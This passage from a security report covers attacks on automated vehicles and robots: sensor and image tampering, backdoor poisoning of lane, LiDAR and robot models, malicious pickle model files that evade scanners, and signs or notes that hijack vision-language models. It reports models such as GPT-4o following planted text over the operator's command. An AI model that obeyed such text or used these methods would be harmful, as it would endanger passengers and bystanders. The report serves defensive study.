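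### Images, files and messages inside the machine

An attacker who controls the first link, between the sensor and the computer, could replace camera frames, repeat old ones or remove points from a LiDAR scan. Gupta and Passerone include such man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker sits between two components and alters the data passing between them, among eight ways to attack vehicle vision. In *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave a simulated attacker access to the LiDAR data but no knowledge of the surrounding scene. The attacker could still seriously disrupt detection and tracking in vehicles that also had cameras. Even delaying one sensor's data can cause problems, because the sensors' data then come from different moments.

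Attackers can also use an image file to exploit the software that opens it. A decoder turns a compressed file into pixels, and a mistake in how it handles lengths or offsets may let a malformed file overwrite memory and run the attacker's code. This happens before a perception model receives the image, so the image doesn't have to deceive anyone. The modified song in Checkoway's study worked in the same way. In August 2025, Apple fixed a flaw in the image-processing library on its phones and computers and said that attackers might already have used the flaw against selected people. Drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as cameras, pose a similar risk and often run with more privileges than ordinary applications.

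Within the computer, middleware carries data from one program to another. ROS 2, a widely used framework for robots and experimental vehicles, organises this data into named topics such as "camera image" or "speed command". Its security module is optional. Without it, any program that joins the network can publish a false obstacle or a false speed. Enabling the module may not be enough, because Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, found four vulnerabilities in it using a model checker, a program that systematically explores a design's possible states.

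### Information from outside

A false map can supply a speed limit, a lane boundary or a traffic jam that doesn't exist. In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert demonstrated a false traffic jam by pulling a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin. Google Maps showed nearly empty streets as jammed because the phones were moving slowly. He didn't hack any system, and the phones reported their positions correctly. The detailed maps that automated cars use come from more controlled sources, but some developers update them with observations from many vehicles, so misleading observations could corrupt them too.

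Vehicles and roadside units can also share what they perceive, which researchers call collaborative perception. A car can then receive data about a pedestrian behind a lorry before its own cameras can detect them. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2024) describes attacks in which a participant sends altered sensor data to make an object appear or disappear in another car's view. These attacks succeeded in over 86% of simulated scenarios. A defence detected 91.5% of them, with a false positive rate of 3%, by having honest vehicles compare which areas they see as free or occupied. This defence needs honest vehicles with a view of the same spot, which may not be present on an empty road.

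Many driverless cars also have a link to remote staff, who can answer a question about a blocked lane or suggest a path. A false answer could send the car into danger, and a blocked link could leave it stranded. Dependence on this link caused delays even without an attacker during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's driverless taxis met so many dark traffic lights that their requests for confirmation overwhelmed the staff. Some cars waited in the road and held up traffic.

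Over-the-air updates give attackers the widest reach, since one who took over a manufacturer's update server could send malicious code to a whole fleet. Updates can also cause failures without an attack. In October 2025, some Jeep plug-in hybrids lost power, in some cases while moving, after their owners installed a genuine manufacturer update.

### Tumours added and removed in CT scans

In the best-known experiment on images in transit, *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) studied what someone on a hospital network could do to a lung scan. A CT scanner produces a stack of X-ray slices that together form a three-dimensional image. The network carries this image to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the server from which radiologists and analysis programs retrieve it.

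Their program cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the centre, fills it in using a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) and pastes the cube back. The network has two parts, which improve by training against each other: a generator learns to produce a filling that matches the surrounding tissue, and a discriminator learns to distinguish the result from a real scan. The researchers trained one version to fill the gap with tissue containing a tumour and another to fill it with tissue without one. The alteration takes milliseconds and needs no human help, so malware could make it while a scan was on its way to the server.

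Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years' experience, then diagnosed a mixture of real and altered scans. At first, they didn't know about the alterations.

| Alteration | Misdiagnosed without a warning | Misdiagnosed after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour added | 99% | 60% |
| Tumour removed | 94% | 87% |

The team also tested a lung cancer screening model that had won the 2017 Kaggle Data Science Bowl. It misdiagnosed every patient in the blind trial whose scan had been altered, as *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) also reports. A second opinion from the model would therefore have confirmed the radiologists' mistakes.

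The warning helped the radiologists with added tumours much more than with removed ones, perhaps because an added tumour leaves something to inspect. The trial after the warning covered only 20 scans, so its percentages are rough. The experiment also stopped at the diagnosis. A biopsy might expose an added tumour before treatment, but a patient whose tumour had been removed from the scan might not get any further tests.

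With the hospital's permission, the team covertly tested whether an attacker could reach the scans in a working hospital. They placed a small device on the network and used it to intercept and manipulate scans on their way from the scanner. The trial with the radiologists took place separately, so nobody made a treatment decision from an altered image.

Hospitals exchange scans in a format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). The standard supports both Transport Layer Security (TLS), which can encrypt and authenticate the connection between two machines, and digital signatures, which can protect the image itself and remain valid in an archive. TLS on every connection would have defeated the hidden device, but not malware on the PACS server, where the scan is no longer in transit. A signature from the scanner would have revealed both kinds of alteration if the radiologist's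 software had checked it.

Both protections are optional, and practice varies. In December 2023, the security firm Aplite reported more than 3,800 DICOM servers that anyone could reach from the internet. The count shows that some institutions run their servers carelessly, but it doesn't measure how many hospitals encrypt scans internally.

### Authenticated camera links

The car industry has specifications for protecting images much closer to their source. The MIPI Alliance, an industry group, maintains CSI-2, a common interface between image sensors and processors. An extension adds a checksum, a frame counter and a timeout for functional safety. These detect accidental errors, lost or duplicated frames and interruptions, but not forgery. Valasek and Miller's false messages to the Toyota had correct checksums and continued the count.

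MIPI Alliance's framework uses the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the data-centre industry. When the car starts, its computer requests the camera's certificate, which links the camera's public key to its manufacturer. The computer then sends a random number, which the camera signs with the matching private key. An attacker who copies the certificate still lacks the private key and can't produce the signature. The two components then establish temporary keys for the images that follow.

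With a shared key k, the camera can protect each frame m with a message authentication code (MAC), the same kind of code that Galileo attaches to its satellite messages. It also includes a counter n, which rises by one with every frame:

tag = MAC(k, n ‖ m)

where ‖ means that the two values follow one another. The computer recalculates the tag and accepts the frame only if the tags match and n is higher than the last accepted value. An altered frame produces a different tag, a replayed frame has an old counter, and an outsider without k can't produce a valid tag for a new one. A counter alone doesn't reveal a long delay, so the computer also needs a time limit.

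A 1920 by 1080 camera running at 30 frames per second sends about 62 million pixels a second, and protecting all of them takes power and produces heat. The MIPI security specification therefore lets designers choose between cryptographic methods and makes encryption optional. An attacker might also leave the frames alone and change the camera's settings, for instance to make every picture too dark. An extension for the control channel protects these commands in either direction between the sensor and the computer. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security* dates the extension to December 2025.

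MIPI Alliance's *Download the MIPI Camera Security White Paper* also mentions substandard and unauthorised components among the threats, and the framework can be used for industrial cameras and other machine vision. But it protects camera data only as far as the computer. Keen Lab found that Autopilot's programs passed camera images to each other through shared memory, where a compromised program could presumably replace a frame after it had passed the link check.

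### Authentication on a small network

CAN messages are harder to protect because a classic message carries no more than eight bytes of data, while a full MAC commonly takes 16. An early proposal spread one MAC over several messages, so a receiver had to wait before it could verify them. Under the car industry's AUTOSAR standard, the sender instead transmits a shortened MAC and part of the counter, and the receiver keeps track of the rest of the counter.

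A shorter code is easier to guess. A random guess at a b-bit code succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵇ. For 24 bits, that is about one in 16.8 million, so an attacker who sent 100 guesses a second would need about two days on average for one success. One accepted message would probably do little among hundreds of genuine ones, and the receiver could raise an alarm after the first few failures. Shared keys are a more serious weakness, because an attacker who compromises one unit can imitate every other unit that holds the same key.

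Network separation limits what a compromised unit can reach. The manufacturer divides the car's network into zones connected by a gateway that forwards only messages on an approved list. For example, the media player may need the car's speed to adjust the volume, but it does not need to send brake commands, so the gateway can block any that come from it, even if they look legitimate.

### Secure boot and signed updates

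These controls assume that the computers run the right software. Secure boot checks this at startup. A small program in permanent memory verifies the manufacturer's signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the driving software has started. If c is the code for the next stage, σ its signature and K the manufacturer's public key, the computer continues only if

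Verify(K, c, σ) = true

An attacker who changes a stored program can't produce a matching signature without the manufacturer's private key, so the changed program won't start. But code that an attacker inserts into a running program can escape notice until the next restart, and restarting doesn't remove the flaw that let the attacker in.

Updates need the same signature check, and the computer must also reject any version number lower than the installed one, because an old version may have a valid signature and a known flaw. The car usually keeps the previous version in a second memory area until the new one has started correctly, so that an interrupted installation doesn't disable it. The server's private key needs the strongest protection, because whoever controls it can sign malicious code that will pass these checks. The signature also covers a learned model's file, but it can't show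 whether somebody hid harmful code in the file before the manufacturer signed it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of its expert-level cyber tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also put one leading open-weight model about five months behind a comparable closed one. Attackers and defenders will therefore probably find flaws in decoders, drivers and gateways more easily, which makes fast, secure updates more valuable. However, AISI cautioned that performance against real-world systems remains unclear, as Kobie reports in *AI is getting better at security*.

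### A valid command with a false meaning

The gamepad attack on the Tesla illustrates a gap that remains with all these controls in place. Even if the same car had secure boot, a gateway and a full-length MAC on every steering command, an attacker could enter through an unknown flaw after the car has started, when secure boot has already finished. The compromised program could then request a sharp left turn on a straight road.

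The command comes from the driving computer, so its origin is correct. The computer's security chip calculates the MAC because the program is allowed to use the key, even if nobody can copy the key. Nothing changes the command on the way, and the counter and timestamp are current. The gateway forwards the command because the driving computer must be able to steer. The steering unit then treats the angle as the driving software's choice for the road ahead, although the software did not choose it.

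A forged lane line could lead to an equally valid steering command without any compromised software. Limiting the steering angle at high speed could reduce the harm from either attack, provided that the steering unit enforces the limit using a speed reading that the driving computer can't change.

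## Tampering with training data and model files

Secure boot and signed updates can ensure that a car runs the software its manufacturer approved, but the manufacturer may not know everything an approved model will do. A reviewer can read a hand-written rule such as "brake if an obstacle is closer than 20 metres", but a lane detector's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training software adjusted to fit a set of examples. Long before the car is switched on, anyone who can change the examples, their labels or the finished model file may be able to change how it will drive.

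### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means putting altered examples into a training set. To create a backdoor, the attacker gives some examples a trigger, such as a particular sticker, and usually pairs them with a wrong answer. The trained model performs normally on clean input and makes the attacker's chosen mistake when the trigger appears. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, whose *MOBA* (2025) attacks LiDAR detectors, write the training objective as

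min_θ E_clean[ L(f_θ(x), y) ] + E_poisoned[ L(f_θ(x′), y*) ]

where f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and the loss L measures how far its output is from the label. The first term is the average loss over clean examples x with correct labels y. The second is the poisoned part, in which x′ contains the trigger and y* is the attacker's label. If the attacker wants a vehicle with the trigger to disappear, y* leaves out that vehicle's box. The developer sees only one dataset and doesn't know that the second term is there.

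The two terms hardly conflict. If no clean example contains the trigger, the model can learn the wrong response to it without getting much worse at anything else. Ordinary tests use clean examples, so they measure only the first term. This is why a backdoor may go undetected during standard validation, as *StepTrigger* (2026) notes.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, studied this risk for developers who outsource training or start from a network someone else trained. They built a classifier with a backdoor that made it read American stop signs as speed limit signs when the stop signs carried a special sticker. Retraining the network for another task did not remove the backdoor, and the sticker still reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

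### A lane detector that follows false lanes

Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, poisoned 10% of CULane, a public dataset with about 88,000 training images of city traffic. They used an image generator to add a patch of mud to the road. In one version of the attack, they moved the lane labels 60 pixels sideways in images 1,640 pixels wide. They then trained a lane detector called LaneATT on the poisoned dataset.

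On clean images, the detector's accuracy fell only from 75.01% to 74.20%, a drop a tester could easily overlook. On images with the mud, the attack's success rate was 74.19%. Accuracy and success rate both measure the share of lane points within 20 pixels of the label, so the poisoned detector followed the attacker's lanes about as accurately as it followed real ones.

For a physical test, the group used traffic cones as the trigger and took 100 photographs in four closed-road settings, by day and night. The success rate was 57% and fell to between 45% and 49% when they digitally added rain, blur or obstructions. The group tested only the detector, with no car acting on its output.

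Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) did include driving in an earlier experiment, described in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They ran backdoored detectors on two real vehicles, also with traffic cones as the trigger. One, a small unmanned vehicle, misidentified a right turn as a left turn and drove into roadside trees.

Han's group needed far less poisoned data. With 20 altered images out of 3,626, or about 0.6%, the trigger changed the predicted direction of travel by 16 to 25 degrees on average, depending on the detector. Altering 100 images raised the range only to 21 to 25 degrees. A car that drove ten metres at 20 degrees off course would end up about 3.4 metres to the side, roughly the width of a lane.

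### Poisoned LiDAR data with correct labels

Chaturvedi and colleagues altered 15% of a LiDAR training set, including the labels, and tested the trigger on a real vehicle in about 500 recordings. The vehicle's bounding box shrank by 90% to 94% with three LiDAR detectors, and by 96% with a detector that also used a camera. The paper calls these figures attack success rates, although for this attack they measure how much the box shrank, not how often the attack worked. The group had left the camera images in the training data unaltered, but this did not protect the combined model, which still learned from the poisoned examples to give the wrong answer.

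Someone who checks the labels may notice these attacks, so Han's group also made poisoned images that look normal and have correct labels at full size. Such an image turns into a picture of a different road, with the trigger on it, when the training software shrinks it to fit the network.

*Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) considers an attacker who never has access to the dataset. The attacker attaches an object to some cars on public roads, where a developer's data-collection vehicles record them. The labels are correct, but the detector learns to associate the object's LiDAR pattern with cars. It may later mistake a pedestrian or cyclist with the same object for a car.

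They simulated this by adding points to recorded scans, and poisoned 16 of 3,260 training frames, or 0.5%. For comparison, they poisoned another detector with a random cluster of points of the same size. The table shows the results for pedestrians and cyclists who carried the trigger.

| Trigger | Reported as a car | Disappeared | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised cluster | 73% | 26% | 1% |
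| Random cluster | 42% | 58% | 0% |

Optimising the trigger made the attacker's chosen mistake more common, but the random cluster disrupted detection just as much. Both detectors were trained on poisoned data, so the comparison doesn't show how a clean detector would respond to a dense cluster of points on a pedestrian, and some of the disappearances might have happened without any poisoning.

The result also comes from a single training run and includes low-confidence detections. On a second type of detector, with 10% of the data poisoned, the random cluster produced more false cars than the optimised one (56.5% against 47.5%). When the researchers counted only more confident detections, the optimised cluster produced more (25.5% against 8%). Parsons and Li describe the study as a proof of feasibility and leave open whether the attack would work with a physical object.

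### Triggers for robots

Vision-language-action models turn images and an instruction directly into movements, so a backdoor in one can control the movement itself. *BadVLA* (2025) attacked OpenVLA, one such model, in simulated tasks. When the trigger was a block of pixels, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time with the trigger present, and the model completed more than 95% of tasks without it. A red mug and a red stick also worked as triggers.

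Later papers tested attacks physically. *AttackVLA* (2025) combined an everyday object with a phrase in the instruction to make robots carry out a long sequence of movements that the attacker had chosen. *FlowHijack* (2026) used ordinary states of a scene, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer, so a person looking for a suspicious sticker would find nothing. It demonstrated the attack on a real robot arm.

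### Labellers, pretrained models and fleet data

How an attacker could poison a driving model depends on who supplies its data. Developers commonly pay outside companies to label their images, and Han and colleagues assume that one of these companies is dishonest. Such a company can change labels directly, without knowing which lane detection algorithm the developer will use. Parsons and Li consider altered labels less realistic, because developers usually review labels they get from outside and closely control the process when they label their own data. Han's group had already acknowledged that wrong labels work only if the developer can't inspect the training images by hand, for instance because there are too many.

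Developers who use a pretrained model rely on a supplier they may never have dealt with. They may not be able to inspect the original training set, and BadNets showed that a backdoor can survive when a model is adapted to a new task.

A manufacturer knows which vehicles supply its fleet data but doesn't control what they film. An attacker still has to get enough poisoned scenes into the training set. Sixteen frames were enough in a set of 3,260, but the same share of a million frames would be about 5,000. It is unclear whether an attack on a large dataset needs a fixed share of the examples or a fixed number. Fleet operators may also favour unusual scenes when they choose what to keep, which could help an attacker whose object looks unusual.

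### Model files that run code

A model file can be dangerous even if its weights are harmless. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. As Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall*, a pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter follows to rebuild the saved object. Some of these instructions import and call functions. Legitimate model files use them to restore weights, but an attacker can add a call to a function that runs system commands. The commands run as soon as someone loads the file, before the model processes any images.

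This has happened on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites 2024 press reports of more than 100 malicious models on the site, and February 2025 reports of others that used broken pickle files to evade detection. Kellas and colleagues describe files that collected information about the user's computer, stole login credentials or gave the attacker remote control. Such access to an engineer's computer at a car company might let an attacker poison the training data or replace the model.

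SafeTensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights, not such instructions. GGUF, another alternative, is common for language models. The risk from ONNX, a format for exchanging models between programs, is less clear. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists it among the formats that can carry code, while Kellas and colleagues say that attackers could abuse it in specific settings but that nobody has observed a real attack.

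Developers have been slow to give up pickle. In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files. Monthly downloads from repositories with such files had risen from 500 million to 2.1 billion over two years, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Many of these repositories also offer a SafeTensors version, but the pickle file remains available.

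Hugging Face runs several scanners that check models' function calls against lists of dangerous functions. Kellas's group got two test models past two leading scanners. One model used functions missing from the lists, and the other called listed functions indirectly. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, has a restricted loader that instead accepts only approved functions, in line with MITRE's advice on input validation. But that loader rejected at least one model in 15.4% of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories the group examined, and some libraries switch it off so that their models will load.

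*PickleBall* analyzes a library's source code to find which functions its models need, and blocks the rest. In tests it stopped all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Like SafeTensors, it protects the computer from code in the file but cannot detect a backdoor in the weights. The BadNets classifier would still misread a stop sign with the special sticker after being converted to SafeTensors.

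### Controls and where they fail

**Data provenance and signatures.** A provenance record shows who collected, labelled and changed each example. If a labelling company turns out to be dishonest, the developer can remove its work and train again. The record helps less in the *Mirage* scenario, where the developer's own vehicle recorded the scene, nobody altered the file, and the object labelled as a car is a car. The harm comes from what the model learns from the examples together.

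Signing the model file has a similar limit, because a supplier who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign a backdoored model.

Software can screen training data for examples that appear altered or that produce unusual activity inside the model. Liao and colleagues asked a vision-language model to find anomalies in 100 poisoned images, and it flagged only 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. These low rates are understandable because cones and mud are normal on roads. One detector of generated images caught 59% of the poisoned CULane images from an earlier mud attack but less than 3% of those from Liao and colleagues. Parsons and Li argue that methods based on a model's internal activity would also be poor at detecting *Mirage*, because the trigger occupies a small part of a scene full of normal objects, but they did not test this.

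**Searching for the trigger.** Neural Cleanse, a well-known defence, tries to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model. For each class c, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that class to clean images x:

min_{m,p} L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), c) + λ‖m‖₁

Here m and p are the patch's mask and pattern, as before, and the last term penalises large masks. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. Han and colleagues point out that this method doesn't apply to lane detectors, which output lines instead of classes.

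A backdoor can also be harder to find when its trigger has several parts. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a robot whose backdoor activates only when an altered image coincides with a particular starting pose. The attacker also trains the model on examples that contain only one of these parts, paired with the correct action, so that neither part activates the backdoor alone. A search that varied only the image would probably miss this backdoor unless the robot happened to start in the right pose.

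**Pruning and retraining.** Pruning removes parts of the network that may store the backdoor. When Liao's group removed 50 of the 512 neurons in LaneATT's final convolutional layer, the attack's success rate barely changed, at 73.67%. Removing 400 reduced it to 15.87% but also cut accuracy on clean images from 74.20% to 21.19%. Han and colleagues found that pruning followed by further training could not remove their backdoor without seriously damaging the detector.

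Retraining the poisoned LaneATT on clean data alone, for 50 passes through the dataset, lowered the attack's success rate only from 74.19% to 63.68%. This is partly because the trigger never appears in clean data, so the training objective no longer rewards the model for responding to it but doesn't penalize the response either. A developer who knew the trigger could add examples of it with correct labels, but finding the trigger is difficult.

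Training a new model from scratch on trusted data avoids this problem because the new model never learns the backdoor. However, the developer needs a complete dataset free of poisoned scenes and has to pay for the whole training run. Many developers use outside services and pretrained models to avoid that cost.

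## Written text that a vision-language model obeys

Ordinary training already teaches a vision-language model to follow written instructions. An attacker who wants a car to obey written text therefore doesn't need a backdoor and only has to put the instruction where the camera will see it.

These models work on tokens, small pieces of text or image that the software represents as lists of numbers. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the usual structure as

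y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))

where I is the camera image and p is the operator's written prompt. The vision encoder f_v and the tokenizer f_t convert the image and the prompt into the same kind of representation. The language model f_l then processes the two together and produces the answer y. Developers can mark which tokens came from the operator and train the model to give them priority, but that priority is only a learned tendency. No separate mechanism prevents the model from treating words in the image as a command. A programmer, by contrast, can send a database a query and a user's data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a query.

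### One sign, three outcomes

Suppose a board beside a junction reads "turn left" while people are crossing the road on the left. A model that treats the text as information weighs it against the rest of the scene and waits for the pedestrians. If someone has added an adversarial pattern to the board, the model may mistake the board for a different sign, which is a perception error. But the model may instead read the words correctly, detect the pedestrians and still obey the text by turning left. Better reading doesn't prevent this mistake and may make it more likely, because the model has to read the text to obey it.

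Text can also mislead a model by stating a false fact. *SceneTAP* (2024) reports that the words "Red light" in a scene can make a model mistake a green traffic light for a red one. Earlier that year, *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography* (2024) used a language model to write misleading text for driving scenes, targeting questions about the number of cars, the objects in view and the action the car should take. CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI") focuses on the action.

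### How CHAI designs a sign

Burbano's team, from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, assumed an attacker who can display a sign but can't touch the vehicle or break into its software. In this black-box attack, the attacker can query the model in advance and knows its task and the operator's prompt. Knowing the prompt is a big advantage, although the team argues that prompts often leak or appear in product documentation.

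The right words were not always enough. In one driving scene with pedestrians ahead, two signs telling the car to go had no effect, but one of them worked after the team changed its colours. CHAI therefore optimises both the meaning and the appearance of a sign. Let π stand for a sign's wording and appearance, and g(Iᵢ, π) for image Iᵢ with that sign in it. The attacker looks for the one sign that produces the desired answer yᵢ* in as many of n images as possible:

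max_π Σᵢ 𝟙[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ*]

Here f is the whole model, and 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Like a printed patch, the sign has to work from more than one view.

There are too many possible phrases to test them all, so the first stage produces a short list. A second language model, given a description of the task and the operator's prompt, suggests a brief command. Software inserts the command into the images in high-contrast colours and checks how often the target model gives the desired answer. The second model uses this score to suggest another phrase.

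The second stage searches for the best combination of phrase and colours. It tries random combinations, keeps the most successful and draws more of the next round from combinations similar to those. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that wording matters most, but appearance can also decide whether an attack succeeds, for reasons the researchers don't yet understand.

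### Three tasks and two models

The team tested CHAI on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the attacker's sign was on the crowded one. The second task used DriveLM, a research driving system that answers a series of questions about a road scene before it chooses an action. In a typical scene, the car should have waited for pedestrians, but the sign told it to move. The third task used CloudTrack, drone software that searches for a vehicle matching a written description. The sign was meant to make CloudTrack mistake a civilian car for a police car.

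The driving images were real photographs from a public dataset, while those for both drone tasks came from a simulator. The target models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5 8B, whose weights are public. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. "New images" are those the team did not use to design the sign.

| Task | Model | New images, no sign | Design images, with sign | New images, with sign |
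|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Emergency landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Aerial tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Aerial tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The university's announcement gives slightly different figures of 95.5% for tracking, 81.8% for driving and 68.1% for landing. The paper's introduction repeats them, but only the driving figure matches the results in the final version. The other two probably come from an earlier version. All three are best cases. With InternVL, the driving system gave the attacker's answer for a third of the new images even without a sign, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points.

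A sign designed for one view of the roofs succeeded 84.4% of the time on that view but 48.4% on new images. The team also made signs that worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, which some bystanders would not understand. In another example, GPT-4o followed the attacker's sign even though a real stop sign was in view.

A conventional adversarial patch did much worse than CHAI in the landing task. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image, and 40% when it covered 64%. The comparison is only approximate because the patch tests used a different model.

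### The robotic car and the simulated drone

For the physical test, the team printed its signs and placed them in a university building, where a small robotic car filmed them under different lighting. GPT-4o gave the attacker's command 87.8% of the time when the sign was on another robotic vehicle and 92.5% when it was nearby, compared with 4.3% without a sign. InternVL's rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4% without a sign. These percentages measure the models' answers to camera images, not collisions. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, but that the sign indicated moving was safe.

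The team also ran the landing task as a closed-loop test in the drone simulator AirSim. The drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but when a sign declared the roof with debris safe, it landed there in 92% of runs. The drone approached along the same flight path each time, so the runs varied less than real emergencies would.

CHAI does not show that a sign can take control of a production vehicle. DriveLM is a research system, and the team had not trained either of the general-purpose target models specifically for driving. Burbano and colleagues leave open how much specialised training would change the results. A production car might have other software that would reject the command.

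### Notes beside a robot arm

Later work examined which kinds of text a model is likely to obey. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan a robot arm's movements. The operator told the models to put a piece of fruit in the blue basket, while a printed note on the table was meant to change the plan. Across 20 different notes, the attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

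Notes that resembled ordinary labels never worked. Notes written as if they came from the control system, an operator or a safety procedure succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator worded the command. A more detailed command did not make these two models safer. When the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, notes containing a different rule began to work, though they had always failed against simpler commands.

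In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so the models had read the text and given it priority over the operator's command. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate to its tendency to overlook text in the scene, and warn that a more conspicuous note might work better. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen explicitly rejected the note in 20.2% of the trials in which the attack failed.

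The study's 5,670 trials are also not fully independent, because each combination of note, command and photograph ran ten times with the models' randomness set to its minimum. The models only produced plans, and no robot arm carried them out.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested 12 models for use in wearable devices and found that larger ones were generally easier to mislead with text in the scene. *INFUSE* (2026) covered 19 models in software agents and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model more robust.

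The highest success rates come mostly from simulation. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 70% to 98% in simulated environments, with an attacker who never queries the target system. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) inserted the attacker's text directly into the robot's observations instead of having a camera read it, and describes its rates as an upper limit. According to the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), researchers have tested several other recent attacks of this kind only in simulation or on experimental robots.

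### Models trained to drive

Large companies have developed driving models that process language, but this does not mean that cars on public roads follow written text. NVIDIA has announced Alpamayo, a family of open models for developers of automated vehicles. The models take camera images and a text instruction, and produce a written explanation and a path for the car. Waymo developed EMMA, the model on which the open-source planning software OpenEMMA is based.

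In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two Alpamayo models by altering the text instruction itself, as faulty speech recognition might. They changed the capitalization, scrambled words and introduced wrong characters without changing the meaning. In closed-loop simulation of 50 recorded scenes, these changes pushed the car's path beyond a set error threshold in 72% of scenes with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. Clearly written malicious instructions had little effect. The models therefore reacted more to how an instruction was written than to what it meant, unlike the models in the CHAI experiments.

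An October 2026 study suggests that driving models often fail to follow even their passengers. You, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Language2Drive*, ran each simulated scene twice with different instructions, such as "turn left" and "go straight", when both were safe. If s₀ and s₁ equal one when the car carries out the respective instruction and zero when it doesn't, then

individual success = average of (s₀ + s₁)/2

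paired success = average of s₀s₁

A car that always turns left, whatever the instruction, has an individual success rate of 50% but a paired success rate of zero. In the CARLA simulator, 93.2% of successful drives had no matching success with the opposite instruction. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 never hit anything or left the road, but it never completed both instructions in a pair.

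A model that barely responds to its passenger may also be hard to control with a sign, but You et al. tested typed instructions, not text in the scene. Such unresponsiveness would still be poor protection, because the same car might ignore a road worker's sign and developers want their models to follow instructions better.

It also does not protect against patterns without words. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which a vehicle displays changing adversarial patches to lead another car to a destination the attacker chooses. The attack worked in closed-loop simulation against two driving systems, including SimLingo, a vision-language-action model. The researchers also demonstrated it with a small physical car.

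So far, most attacks that use readable text against driving models have involved still images. In a 2026 competition, entrants attacked models that answer questions about driving scenes from six camera views. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes one entry that placed matching text in several of the views.

### Ranking, masking and restricting

The robot-arm study provides the clearest measurements of possible defences. The table shows the attack success rate with each one.

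| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Second check of the plan by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Masking all text in the image | 0% | 0% | 0% |

**Ranking the sources of instructions.** The warning in the prompt is a simple way to give the operator's command priority over text in the scene. It worked well for Gemini, but when the operator's command included the full sorting rule, GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes every time. *INFUSE* also found that stronger instructions were the most effective single defence for software agents, although their effect on the agents' normal work varied between models.

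Developers could instead train the ranking into the model. Burbano's group suggests training models to ignore commands in the scene, but has not measured the effect. *Vision and Language* (2026) gives an example of a ranking for cars, in a prompt that tells OpenEMMA to follow the passenger by default but choose the safest alternative when a request would be dangerous. Roadside instructions are harder to rank because a police officer's sign, which should override the passenger's request, reaches the model through the same camera as an attacker's sign.

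**Masking or classifying text.** Masking software finds text in an image and covers it with a plain colour before the model receives it. This stopped every attack in the robot-arm study, where the task did not require reading, but a car needs to read stop signs. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) raised this objection when they presented *CHAI* at a conference, and asked how a system could tell which signs are legitimate, since not all legitimate signs stay in one place.

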